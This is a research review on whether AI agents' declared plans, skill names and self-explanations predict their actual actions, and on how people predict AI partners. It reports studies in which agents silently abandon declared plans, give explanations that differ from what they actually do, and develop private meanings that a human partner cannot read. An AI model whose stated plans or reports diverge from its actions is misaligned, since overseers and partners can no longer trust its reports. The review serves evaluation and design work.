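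Lee and colleagues tried to protect the English by also rewarding the first agent for sentences that a language model found likely. This raised the English score to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on which texts the language model had learned from. But fluent sentences could still lose meaning. One fairly fluent sentence about an old man in a black jacket left out "black". Adding a reward for matching the photograph that the caption described raised the English score as high as 26.24, nearly back to where it started, and the German was also better than with neither reward. The study had no human listeners, so the scores measure how much the English changed, but not how many people it would have misled.

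Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested their agents with people in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker agent described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the harder pairs of scenes, they compared human listeners with an agent listener that had trained alongside the speaker.

| How the speaker learned | Agent listener | Human listeners |
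|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions and reward together, with more weight on reward | 94% | 71% |
| Captions first, then reward for choosing among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

Training the speaker on reward after training it on captions helped the agent listener but lowered human listeners' scores by 16 points. The last speaker in the table did best with people. Its training taught it only which caption to send and did not change the part that wrote the captions.

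Lazaridou and colleagues describe three types of damage. Sentences may become ungrammatical, or they may stop matching the picture, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. The third and subtler type is *pragmatic drift*, in which the speaker relies on the listener to interpret a message differently from how people would.

One experiment isolated pragmatic drift by making a speaker choose only among true captions that people had written for the picture. When training affected only this choice, human listeners were right 92% of the time and the agent listener 88%. When training could also change how both agents processed the images, the agent listener improved to 96% and human listeners dropped to 88%, though the English was as good as before. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the agent listener picked correctly,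 presumably because the two agents had settled on some extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

Even an accurate label could carry an extra meaning that a human partner doesn't know. A cook might fetch an onion every time it announced "fetch onion", while an AI partner from the same training run had also learned that the announcement means going round the kitchen clockwise. A human partner would know that the cook was fetching an onion but not which way it was going, and would walk into the cook.

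### Stated plans and actual behaviour in language-model agents

An agent that writes its plans with a general-purpose language model does not need to invent a code with a training partner, but its actions can still differ from its plan for reasons that need different fixes. The agent may try to follow the plan and fail, switch to another plan without saying so, or give a wrong account of what it is doing from the start.

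*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' actions differ from their declared plans, but did not separate these causes. Three models wrote a plan and then worked through a task one action at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A program counted the plan as kept if every step it could score happened in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

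| Share of runs that kept the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

In the household tasks, the models followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. This standard is harsh, since skipping one step counts as much as abandoning the plan. The percentages in the table are also rough, because even people hardly agree on whether an agent followed its plan. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35, and the program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34.

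The mismatch can be far smaller when a model announces only its next move. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Wang had models play poker and end their reasoning with a line naming their decision, such as "call" or "raise". The action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. DeepSeek-Reasoner included the line in only 62% of its responses.

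When Wang also tried a program that worked out the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch jumped to 26.4% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. The models had mentioned several options before settling on one, and the program often picked the wrong one. Anyone who extracts a cook's announcements from free text could make the same mistake and blame the agent for it. A skill name on a display is more like Wang's decision line than like a seven-step plan, but a skill takes several moves, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

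**Failure to execute.** Agents that operate phones often reason correctly and then do the wrong thing. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents on three datasets that give the correct action for each step. The agents took a wrong action after correct reasoning more often than they took a correct action after wrong reasoning. The problem was smaller in larger models but still sizeable. The program that judged which action the reasoning implied was also given the phone's screen, so it may have inferred the correct action from it when the reasoning was vague. The study also didn't count a mismatch when the reasoning and the action were both wrong but disagreed with each other, though this would mislead a human partner too.

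*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of models navigating simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. By analogy, a cook could have the information that a pot needs an onion and still head for the dishes.

Some agents divide the work between a planner and an actor, which can interpret the situation differently. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a mismatch rate of 26.5% when Claude Opus 5 plays both roles and 41.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol does. Even when the actor got full marks for following its sub-goals, 82.9% of cases contained at least one mismatch. The rates dropped to 9.6% and 2.5% when text descriptions replaced screenshots. A cooking agent that receives every position as data is probably closer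 to those lower figures, but its planner could still miscount the onions in a pot.

An agent can also run out of time. Oota and colleagues built agents with code that enforced the order of a plan's steps. On household tasks with plans of 10 to 13 steps, grouped under sub-goals, these agents finished the whole plan only 30% to 41% of the time. A partner could still have used the plan to predict the next step, but the agent often would not have reached the last one.

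**Silent replanning.** The closest evidence on unannounced changes of plan comes from coding agents. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the code and check the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. When the researchers changed the instructions to put the test after the fix, Devstral-small still wrote the test first.

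Some of these changes were sensible, since writing a test to reproduce an obvious bug may waste time. But an observer who relies on the plan will be wrong about what the agent does, even if the agent had a good reason for the change. The standard plan came with the agent software and the researchers wrote its variations, so the results may not carry over to plans that an agent writes itself. The researchers also compared actions only with the original plan, so we don't know whether the agents mentioned their changes along the way.

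Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3, left it about the same for the other three models, and helped all four fix more bugs. Designers of a cooking agent could likewise repeat the announced skill in the prompt before each decision. Compliance was 13% lower, on average, on a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training. A cooking agent that follows its announced skills in the five standard kitchens may therefore follow them less reliably in a new one.

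**Inaccurate self-report.** An agent's explanation can be wrong even when its announcement is right. In another of Wang's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its estimated chance of winning the hand, the chance it needed to justify staying in, the rule it was using and its decision. In one hand it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%, restated a rule that required it to raise, and then called. It was following a more cautious rule than the one it had written. Of 218 such lapses, 99.5% were more cautious than the written rule. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the lapses from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

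Someone who read only the decision line would nearly always have been right about what came next, but trusting the written rule would have led them to expect raises that never came. Wang also mentions earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning left out cues that had swayed their answers, and current frontier models may still do this. Neither Wang nor Dong and colleagues tested what agents report after acting, such as a cook saying it has filled a pot when it hasn't.

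### Checks to run

A designer can begin with a word-by-action table like the one from the strategy game. Each row is a skill name that the agent announced, and each column is an action it took next. The figures below are invented and assume 100 announcements of each name.

| Announced | Picked up an onion | Picked up a dish | Served soup | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fetch onion" | 88 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
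| "Fetch dish" | 31 | 62 | 0 | 7 |
| "Serve soup" | 0 | 4 | 90 | 6 |

The average name accuracy is 80%, but "fetch dish" is right only 62% of the time. A partner who reads "fetch dish" and goes for an onion will find the agent at the onions in nearly a third of cases. Each name's accuracy should be judged against the other rows. If the agent picked up onions 88% of the time whatever it announced, "fetch onion" would be just as accurate, but reading it wouldn't help the partner predict what the agent would do.

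Before looking at the results, the designer has to decide what counts as doing what a skill's name says. For "fetch onion", the test might be that the next thing the cook picks up is an onion. That definition should come from what people in the naming tests expected, which may differ from the programmer's own reading. The actions should come from the game's log and the announcements from a fixed field, to avoid the error that Wang found with free text. If some cases need human judgement, two people should label a sample independently to see whether they agree.

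The last column includes the failures that Jacob and colleagues' table left out. Replays can help explain both these failures and the wrong pickups. A cook that heads for the onions and gets stuck behind its partner has failed to execute. One that starts towards the onions, then turns towards the dishes under the same label, has changed its plan without updating the label. One that heads for the dishes from its first step probably had the wrong label. Better movement would fix the first problem and a display that updates on time would fix the second, but a wrong label calls for a new name or more training.

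If the agent has a separate executor, the designer can also send it commands by hand to see how it handles commands that its usual instructor rarely sends. Each command has to make sense in the situation, because sending "serve soup" in a kitchen with no soup doesn't fairly test whether the executor does what the command says.

The next check is to swap the instructor for one that has never trained with the executor. Ideally, the new instructor is a person who chooses commands from the same menu. A program that imitates people is cheaper and can run after every change. Lazaridou and colleagues had some success with a similar stand-in, a listener trained on human captions and then kept fixed. Its accuracy was within five points of the human listeners' for most of their speakers, but eight points too high for one.

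A new instructor may also be worse at strategy, so the designer should record how often the executor does what the command means as well as the team's score. The designer could also try the reverse swap, pairing the newly trained instructor with the executor from before joint training. If the words have kept their meanings, the old executor should still carry out the new instructor's commands correctly. Jacob and colleagues did not report this combination.

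Pairing the agent with a new partner can also reveal private meanings that a word-by-action table would miss. In the table, "fetch onion" would count as correct every time, even if the training partner had learned to take it as "I'm going clockwise". If a new partner reads the same accurate labels and keeps colliding with the agent, the old partner was probably relying on something the labels don't express.

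Designers need to repeat both checks after each round of training and after any change to the underlying language model or its prompt. In the strategy game, swapping instructors lowered the jointly trained executor's win rate by 17.3 points, and by 27.7 points after training three times as long. The larger drop doesn't prove that the executor drifted further, because it had improved with both instructors, only more with its own. Its win rate with the imitating instructor rose from 48.4% to 59.2%. Remaking the word-by-action table from the same saved situations each time would show whether the executor's responses to the words had also changed. If the score for "fetch dish" has dropped from 90% to 62%, the designer can go back to the earlier executor or hide that name until further training fixes the problem.

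## Measuring whether a person can predict the next action

Even a clear, accurate skill name doesn't tell a partner everything the agent will do next. To measure how much people can predict, researchers ask them to predict the agent's next action and then compare their answers with what it does. Some score the answers by having observers label each action, while others estimate how probable a correct prediction was.

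### Labelling each action

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015; conference version 2017), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that people make sense of a robot by grouping its actions into larger tasks, such as "picking up cup". An observer who knows the robot's goal watches one action at a time. After each action, they mark the task it serves and the task they expect next. They leave the current task blank if the action makes no sense to them, and the next task blank if they can't tell what is coming or think nothing remains to be done.

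For a plan with *N* actions, the scores are

explicability = actions with a current task ÷ *N*

predictability = correct expectations of the next task ÷ (*N* + 1)

The extra 1 is for what the observer expects before the robot acts. An expectation is correct if it matches the next different task the observer marks. It scores zero if the observer couldn't explain the current action. Once no tasks remain, leaving the next task blank counts as correct.

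In the paper's example, a rover on a small grid has to put a box in a storage area and observe two marked places, so the possible tasks are collect, store and observe. The table gives the labels for the rover's starting position and first four actions.

| What the rover does | Current task | Expected next task | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at its starting point | Start | Collect | Yes |
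| Moves to a square with a box | Collect | Store | No |
| Loads the box | Collect | Store | No |
| Moves towards a place to observe | Observe | Store | No |
| Moves back again | Blank | Blank | No |

If these four actions were the whole plan, three of the four would have a current task, so explicability would be 0.75. Only one of the five expectations is right, so predictability would be 0.2. The observer can explain most of the rover's actions but usually fails to predict the next one.

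The example also shows some weaknesses in the scores. The rover's third action counts as explicable because the observer thought the rover was going to observe something, even though it then turned back without doing so. An action gets this score whenever the observer has an explanation for it, even if the explanation is wrong. Predictability has a similar problem, since it compares the observer's expectations with their own later labels. Someone who consistently misread a robot could still score well, so a designer should also compare the labels with the agent's log.

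The wrong guess that the rover would store the box next also counts twice, because collecting the box took two actions. In a kitchen where fetching an onion takes twelve steps, one mistake could count twelve times. Asking for one prediction per skill would avoid this. The list of tasks matters too, because without a label for "get out of the way", a cook that steps aside will look inexplicable.

Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a simpler method, asking a person directing a simulated search robot whether each of the robot's actions made sense after it happened. This is quick enough to use during a task, but it measures only explicability. Although their scores also counted every human action as explicable, plans made with real people averaged only 0.811, so a designer shouldn't expect a good cook to score 1.

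### The probability of predicting the rest

Labels show whether an observer was right, but not how much doubt the agent's behaviour left. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, address this with *t-predictability*. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions infers all the remaining ones:

P(*a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*_T | *S*, *G*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

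Here *S* is the starting situation, *G* is the goal and *a*_T is the last action. When *t* is 0, the observer must predict the entire plan from the goal alone.

A robot can make the rest of its plan easier to predict by choosing a less efficient start. In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, it travels further, but an observer can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

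To calculate t-predictability, Fisac and colleagues need a model of what the observer expects. They assume that people expect a *noisily rational* agent, one that usually picks a cheap way to finish the task and picks costlier ways less often. If completion *i* has cost *cᵢ*, its probability is

e^(−β*cᵢ*) ÷ Σ e^(−β*cⱼ*)

where the sum covers every possible completion. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. When β is 0, the observer thinks every completion is equally likely. As β grows, the observer becomes more certain that the agent will choose the cheapest one.

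Suppose a cook is holding an onion, with the left pot 10 steps away and the right pot 11. If β is 1, the observer gives the left pot a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the right pot is 14 steps away, the left pot's probability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a simpler score that rises as the observer considers fewer completions possible. It would be the same for both kitchens, since each has two pots. The noisily rational model reflects that the choice is much easier to predict in one kitchen than in the other. But it depends only on the difference in steps, so it would also give 0.73 for pots 110 and 111 steps away, when few people would notice the extra step.

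The choice of β also affects the predicted probabilities. Fisac and colleagues set it to 1 before their experiment, but they note that researchers can estimate it from participants' answers and should expect it to be lower for harder tasks. If 60% of people predicted the left pot when it was 10 steps away and the right pot was 11, the odds would be 1.5 to 1 and β would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With the right pot 14 steps away, the left pot's probability would then be 0.84, compared with 0.98 when β is 1. The value of β also depends on the units, so at six steps a second, a β of 1 per step is the same as 6 per second.

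A real plan may have too many completions to add up. Fisac and colleagues therefore included only the lowest-cost ones, because high-cost completions contribute very little to the sum. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut gave the same plan as the full calculation 242 times when *t* was 1 and 263 times when it was 2.

The result is only a forecast of what people will predict. It correlated well with people's accuracy in Fisac and colleagues' experiment (0.87), but their robot chose an order of targets and nobody got in its way. In a shared kitchen, the best pot for the agent may depend on what its partner does, or on a habit from training that a newcomer can't know about.

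### How much a name should change a prediction

The same model can show how much an observer should learn from hearing a skill's name. The calculation below is illustrative, and none of the studies above tested it.

Suppose the pots are 10 and 11 steps away again, and the cook announces "left pot" or "right pot". Whichever pot it is about to use, it announces the correct one 80% of the time. Its name accuracy, averaged over all its announcements, is therefore 80%. Bayes' rule combines this with what the observer already expected. After "left pot", the probability of the left pot is

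(0.73 × 0.8) ÷ (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2) = 0.92

After "right pot", the probability of the right pot is

(0.27 × 0.8) ÷ (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2) = 0.60

An announcement that confirms what the observer expected raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.92, while a surprising one raises it from 0.27 to only 0.60. A partner most needs to hear the surprising announcements, but they are also more likely to be mistakes.

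An imperfect name helps when the situation leaves the observer in real doubt, but it can make predictions worse when the next action is already easy to guess. Without a name, the observer's best guess is always the left pot, which is correct 73% of the time. Following the announced name raises this to 80%. But if the right pot is 14 steps away, guessing the left pot is already correct 98% of the time, and an observer who believed every announcement would be correct only 80% of the time. Even after hearing "right pot", the observer should give it a probability of only about 7%.

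This assumes that the observer knows how accurate the names are and that the agent is equally likely to make either mistake. A newcomer doesn't know the accuracy and may treat the name as certain or ignore it, so only a test with people can show what newcomers do.

### A test protocol

The protocol below combines methods from several studies, and no one has run it in this form.

A program pauses the game just after the agent has chosen a new skill. The participant predicts what the agent will achieve next, such as holding an onion or a dish, and then which low-level action it will take next. Overcooked has six such actions. Participants also give their confidence in each answer as a percentage, which researchers can compare with t-predictability.

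Each option for the next skill should be a picture of that skill's result. If the options were skill names, a participant who saw "fetch onion" on the display could choose "fetch onion" from the list without knowing what it meant.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants predicted a language model's answers to yes/no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The instructions, which are a useful template, told them to predict the model's answer and not to give their own view of the right one. A cooking test needs the same warning, because an experienced player may otherwise choose what the agent should do instead of predicting what it will do. Hong and Roth also asked for a short written reason, which can help researchers tell understanding from a lucky guess.

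For longer predictions, Fisac and colleagues had participants click on the remaining targets in the order they expected. They counted how many of these sequences were entirely right and measured *edit distance*, the number of single changes needed to turn the predicted sequence into the real one. If someone predicts "onion, onion, dish, serve" and the cook does "onion, dish, serve", the edit distance is 1. Right-or-wrong scoring would count this prediction the same as one that was completely wrong.

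Different groups would see different information.

| Condition | What participants see | What it helps measure |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | A still picture of the kitchen | How well people can guess from the situation |
| Name only | The picture and the correct skill name | What the name adds to the situation |
| Behaviour only | The last few seconds of play | What people learn by watching |
| Both | The play and the correct name | What the name adds for someone who is watching |
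| Random name | The play and a name drawn at random | Whether any label changes people's answers |
| Misleading name | The play and the name of a different skill | How much people rely on a wrong name |

Suppose, for illustration, that people predict the agent's next action correctly 70% of the time from its behaviour alone, 75% when they also see the correct name of its skill, and 35% when they see a wrong name. A correct name raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 35, so the agent would have to name its skill correctly more than 87.5% of the time for displaying names to improve predictions overall. That threshold might change as people learned how often the names were wrong. Wrong names can also make participants distrust later ones, so they need to be tested on a separate group.

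With six possible actions, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, but simple rules can do much better. If a cook usually keeps walking in the same direction, predicting a repeat of the last action may be right more than half the time. Studies should therefore compare their results with random guessing, always choosing the most common answer, and always repeating the last action. Participants also need to beat the picture-only group before anyone can credit the name or the behaviour for their accuracy.

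If the agent nearly always makes the obvious move, people can score well without knowing anything about this particular agent. About half the pauses should therefore come from moments when it did something else. Surprising moves would be rarer in a normal game than in this test, so researchers should report scores for obvious and surprising moves separately.

The test should include kitchens that participants did not practise in, because someone who has watched ten rounds in Cramped Room may remember what the cook does there. It should also include some kitchens that the agent did not train in. Researchers can also change one detail of a familiar scene, such as filling a pot or moving the partner into the corridor, and run the agent again to see what it does. They should choose several kinds of change in advance. Hong and Roth varied each of 50 questions in seven ways, and how much the explanations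 seemed to help depended on the type of variation.

Asking the same person before and after they see a name keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison. But a second look at the scene alone may improve the answer, so a comparison group should get a second look without a name. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, the test needs about 290 independent answers in each condition, and several answers from one person aren't fully independent.

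Pausing the game gives people longer to think than they would have in a real kitchen, so some trials should run at full speed. Fisac and colleagues did this with a robot that shut down five power sources in turn. Participants steered a small robot to the third, fourth and fifth sources to jam the sensors there before the other robot arrived, and their route showed the order they expected it to follow. In Overcooked, a participant could put a dish where they thought the agent would need it. Clumsy steering would cause some misplaced dishes, so the paused questions would still be useful.

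### Easier measures and what they miss

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict what an agent will do, so asking them how well they understand the agent is much quicker than testing their predictions but can mislead. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, compared explanations of a simulated rescue agent. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with one type of explanation than with another, yet participants showed no clear preference between them. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also didn't reliably spot false statements.

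Ratings are still useful because high ones may mean that people are comfortable with an agent, but they don't show that people can predict what it will do. In Yu Zhang and colleagues' test with a real robot, people's ratings of how comprehensible a plan was agreed fairly well with their action-by-action labels. But the only task label was "building tower", so the test couldn't show whether people knew what the robot would do next.

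Team score is an even less direct measure of whether a person can predict the next action. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one cook's action enabled a useful action by the other, such as when one left an onion on a counter and the other cooked it. When people played with AI agents in the Forced Coordination layout, teams that did this more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. In the Counter Circuit layout, where either cook can make soup alone, the correlation was only 0.19. The agents there failed to take up 70% to 98% of the human players' attempts to cooperate, depending on the agent.

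The team's score doesn't test whether a person can predict the agent. Someone who doesn't understand the agent can make up for it by doing more of the work, and someone who predicts it perfectly may be too slow to use the prediction. Counting useful exchanges reveals more about teamwork than the score does, but it doesn't test prediction either, because a cook may leave an onion on the counter hoping the agent will take it, without knowing whether it will.

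Another shortcut is to have an AI model make the predictions instead of people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how other models would classify texts. They balanced the test so that a predictor that always gave the correct classification would score 50%. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40% of the other models' mistakes there. Adding explanations changed their answers only slightly. If an AI predictor shares an agent's tendencies in this way, it may predict the agent more easily than a person would.

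Poché and colleagues also tried hiding the class names. A useless explanation that only named the predicted class then did better than every real explanation method, because it revealed what the hidden labels stood for. Using skill names as the answer options in the kitchen test creates the same problem.

AI predictors can also assume the wrong strategy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4 ambiguous moments from an agent that explored every room before clearing rubble. GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, and without a description of the agent's decision rules, GPT-4 explained none of these moments correctly. In a kitchen, such a predictor might describe what a sensible cook would do and miss the habits of the particular cook it is observing.

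The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, largely because the stronger model already predicted well without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. In that study, explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones. A designer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation depending on the predictor.

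In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whether a human observer would find a robot's behaviour legible, predictable or explicable. The models did well on plain descriptions but became unreliable when the researchers added irrelevant or inconsistent information, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible robot" in print too small for the observer to read.

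More recent studies found other differences between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 AI models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, cooperated more and often gave more favourable ratings. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Neither study involved predicting an agent's next action, but if a skill name confuses only some people, testing it on similar, cooperative simulated users could easily miss the problem.

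AI predictors can still help designers try out a test before recruiting people, for example by finding pauses where the answer is too obvious. Before using a predictor more widely, a designer should give it the same pauses and names as a group of people, including the misleading names, and compare their answers one by one. A predictor could match people's average score but make mistakes on different skills, in which case it would not help the designer decide which names to change.

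## When people predict an AI partner correctly

People predict an agent well when it has few sensible things to do, when they know its goal, and when it behaves roughly as they would. They also predict it better when its first moves reveal its later ones, or when they have read an accurate description of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people watched robots move or read a language model's explanations of its own answers. None of them tested whether people can predict what an agent will do next from the name of its skill, so they are only indirect evidence about skill names.

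### A start that gives away the rest

Fisac and colleagues tested whether an informative start to a robot's plan helps people predict the rest. In their online experiment, each robot had to visit five or six targets. They recruited 242 people and excluded 42 who failed attention checks, leaving 200.

Each participant watched three robots. The efficient robot took the shortest route through all the targets. The one-target robot took the route that people should find easiest to predict after seeing it reach its first target, even if that route was longer. The two-target robot took the route that should be easiest to predict after its first two targets.

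Participants first practised finding short routes in 15 layouts, then saw each robot in the same layouts. Some guessed the robot's whole route before it moved, some guessed the rest after it had reached one target, and some after it had reached two. They then watched what the robot did.

| Targets shown before the guess | Robot that people predicted best | Robot that people preferred during the test |
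|---|---|---|
| None | Efficient | Efficient |
| One | One-target | One-target |
| Two | Two-target, though not reliably better than one-target | One-target and two-target about equally |

How well people predicted the robot depended less on the number of possible routes than on the number of sensible ones. In a layout with five targets, the remaining targets can be reached in 24 orders after the first target and only six after the second. Yet people who had seen the efficient robot reach two targets were not reliably better at predicting it than people who had seen it reach one.

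Across the layouts, t-predictability correlated with people's success at 0.87 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.91). A designer could therefore use it to find confusing layouts before recruiting participants, at least for tasks this simple.

The choice of layouts favoured the clearer robots. Fisac and colleagues started with 270 random layouts, kept the 176 in which all three robots would take different routes, and from those chose the 15 where clearer planning was expected to help most. The benefit would probably be smaller in a typical layout.

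They then tested whether people could use their predictions while busy with something else. In the task with five power sources, 14 people from the Berkeley community steered the small robot through four trials with the efficient robot and four with the one-target robot. A trial failed if the larger robot reached a source whose active sensor the participant had not jammed. The mix of layouts was fairer this time and included some where online participants had predicted the efficient robot better.

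People completed significantly more trials with the one-target robot and more often jammed the sensors in the right order. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred working with it, and its questionnaire ratings were 0.87 points higher on average. The sample is small, but this is stronger evidence than the online test of what would happen in a shared kitchen, because people had to act on their guesses in time.

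### Knowing the goal, and one's own part in it

In both of these experiments, everyone knew that the robot had to visit every target. A partner who doesn't know the goal has to work it out from the agent's movements, and people seem to do this by considering only a few plans.

In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 people part of an agent's path as it collected coloured shapes to build an item. In each of nine tasks, participants rated how likely the agent was to be building each of four items. They compared these ratings with two models of the observer. One takes into account every plan that could produce each item, while the other gives extra weight to plans that are easy to foresee from the path so far.

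People's ratings correlated with the first model at 0.765 and with the second at 0.916. The first model fitted the ratings less well when the agent had more parts left to collect. The researchers designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the gap would be smaller in everyday cases. A few people gave ratings closer to the first model.

An AI cook might take an onion from a far pile because that will leave it next to the dishes it needs later. This is efficient over the whole plan, but a partner thinking only about the current soup may conclude that the cook is going for a dish. If the cook assumed its partner had considered every plan, it would overestimate how clear its actions were.

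A person who shares a job with several agents also needs to know which part to do. In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, Habibian and Losey (2022) let a team of robots choose both how to divide the work and how to move. Their program considers every way of dividing the subtasks and finds the movements that would make each division easiest to recognise. It then picks the division that an observer should recognise most easily. For example, if two robot arms and a person are clearing three tennis balls from a table, both arms might reach towards one end and leave the ball at the other end for the person.

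The calculation changes when the person takes part instead of watching. Which arm takes which ball no longer matters to them, so the program adds up the probabilities of all the divisions of the work that give the person the same job. Similarly, several AI cooks sharing a kitchen with a person would make it obvious that none of them is going to serve the soup.

Fifty people recruited online watched videos of three-agent teams in two games. One was a version of Overcooked with lettuce, tomatoes, a cutting board and plates, and in the other, agents headed for targets in an open space. The videos stopped after three, six and nine seconds, and each time participants guessed what every agent was doing. In both games, more people identified all three subtasks correctly when the team had divided the work for clarity rather than for speed. Their guesses also improved as the videos went on.

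Participants said they would rather join the clear team in 111 of 150 comparisons in the open-space game, and they significantly preferred it in Overcooked too. But Habibian and Losey deliberately used fast teams that were hard to follow, so they did not test how much clarity adds to a fast team that people can already follow.

In another test, 11 people sat at a table with two real robot arms and had to work out which ball to take. They pressed a button to pause the arms once they felt sure. They chose the right ball more often with the clear teams, but they didn't choose any sooner. Perhaps people waited until they felt equally sure with both kinds of team, but were wrong more often with the fast teams. Overcooked has no pause button, so waiting would slow the pair down.

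Preferences are weaker evidence here than guesses, because people want more from a team than clarity. Another 50 online participants compared clear teams with teams that were clear and fair. In Overcooked, 77% of their choices were for the fair team, which gave every agent the same number of subtasks.

### Doing what the person would have done

Even someone who knows the goal may be confused by a method they would not have chosen. Yu Zhang and colleagues filmed a robot building towers of three to five blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones. In one scenario, the plan that took the least effort was to leave a heavy block where it was and stack two light ones on top. To viewers who couldn't tell the blocks apart, this looked like needless work.

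Thirteen people each labelled 16 videos of a robot building towers, with two plans for each of eight towers. When the robot followed its most efficient plan, they could explain 77.8% of its actions as part of building the tower. When it followed a plan that the researchers' program had chosen to be easy to explain, they could explain 97.3%. On a ten-point scale of comprehensibility, the most efficient plans scored 6.92 on average and the plans chosen to be easy to explain scored 9.65.

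The experiment deliberately used towers whose optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary towers. People also labelled each action after seeing it, and many actions that make sense afterwards are hard to predict. The result therefore supports choosing familiar methods to avoid confusing people, but it is only indirect evidence about whether people can predict what an AI partner will do.

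The trouble in this experiment came from missing information. The robot's plan was reasonable to anyone who knew the blocks' weights, so painting the heavy ones red might have helped as much as changing the plan. An AI cook's partner can see the whole kitchen but not the habits the cook picked up in training, and a description could provide that information.

Comments from Fisac and colleagues' online participants show how differently people can judge the same behaviour. The two-target robot often began with moves that looked pointless. People who saw both moves predicted it well, but some still found it misleading. Those who saw fewer moves were harsher, and one wrote that it seemed to be "trying to trip me up on purpose". The efficient robot also came across badly among people who had seen at least one move. One wondered whether it really was the most efficient and they were too dumb to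 see it.

The one-target robot received the most favorable comments, with people describing it as sensible and logical. Its first move could be a little odd, but the rest of its route was easy to follow. People may therefore accept brief unexpected behavior if the reason soon becomes clear.

### Reading an accurate description

A description in words can tell people things they could not work out by watching. Most studies of this have used language models that answer questions and then explain their answers. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation of one answer lets people predict the model's answers to altered questions.

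In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said that it wasn't. The explanation was factually sound but still misled people about the model.

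Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam to read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and infer each model's answers to related yes/no questions. The inferences matched the models' real answers 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and the type of explanation. These figures cover only the roughly 59% of questions to which the explanation implied an answer. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so some of the success may have come from common sense.

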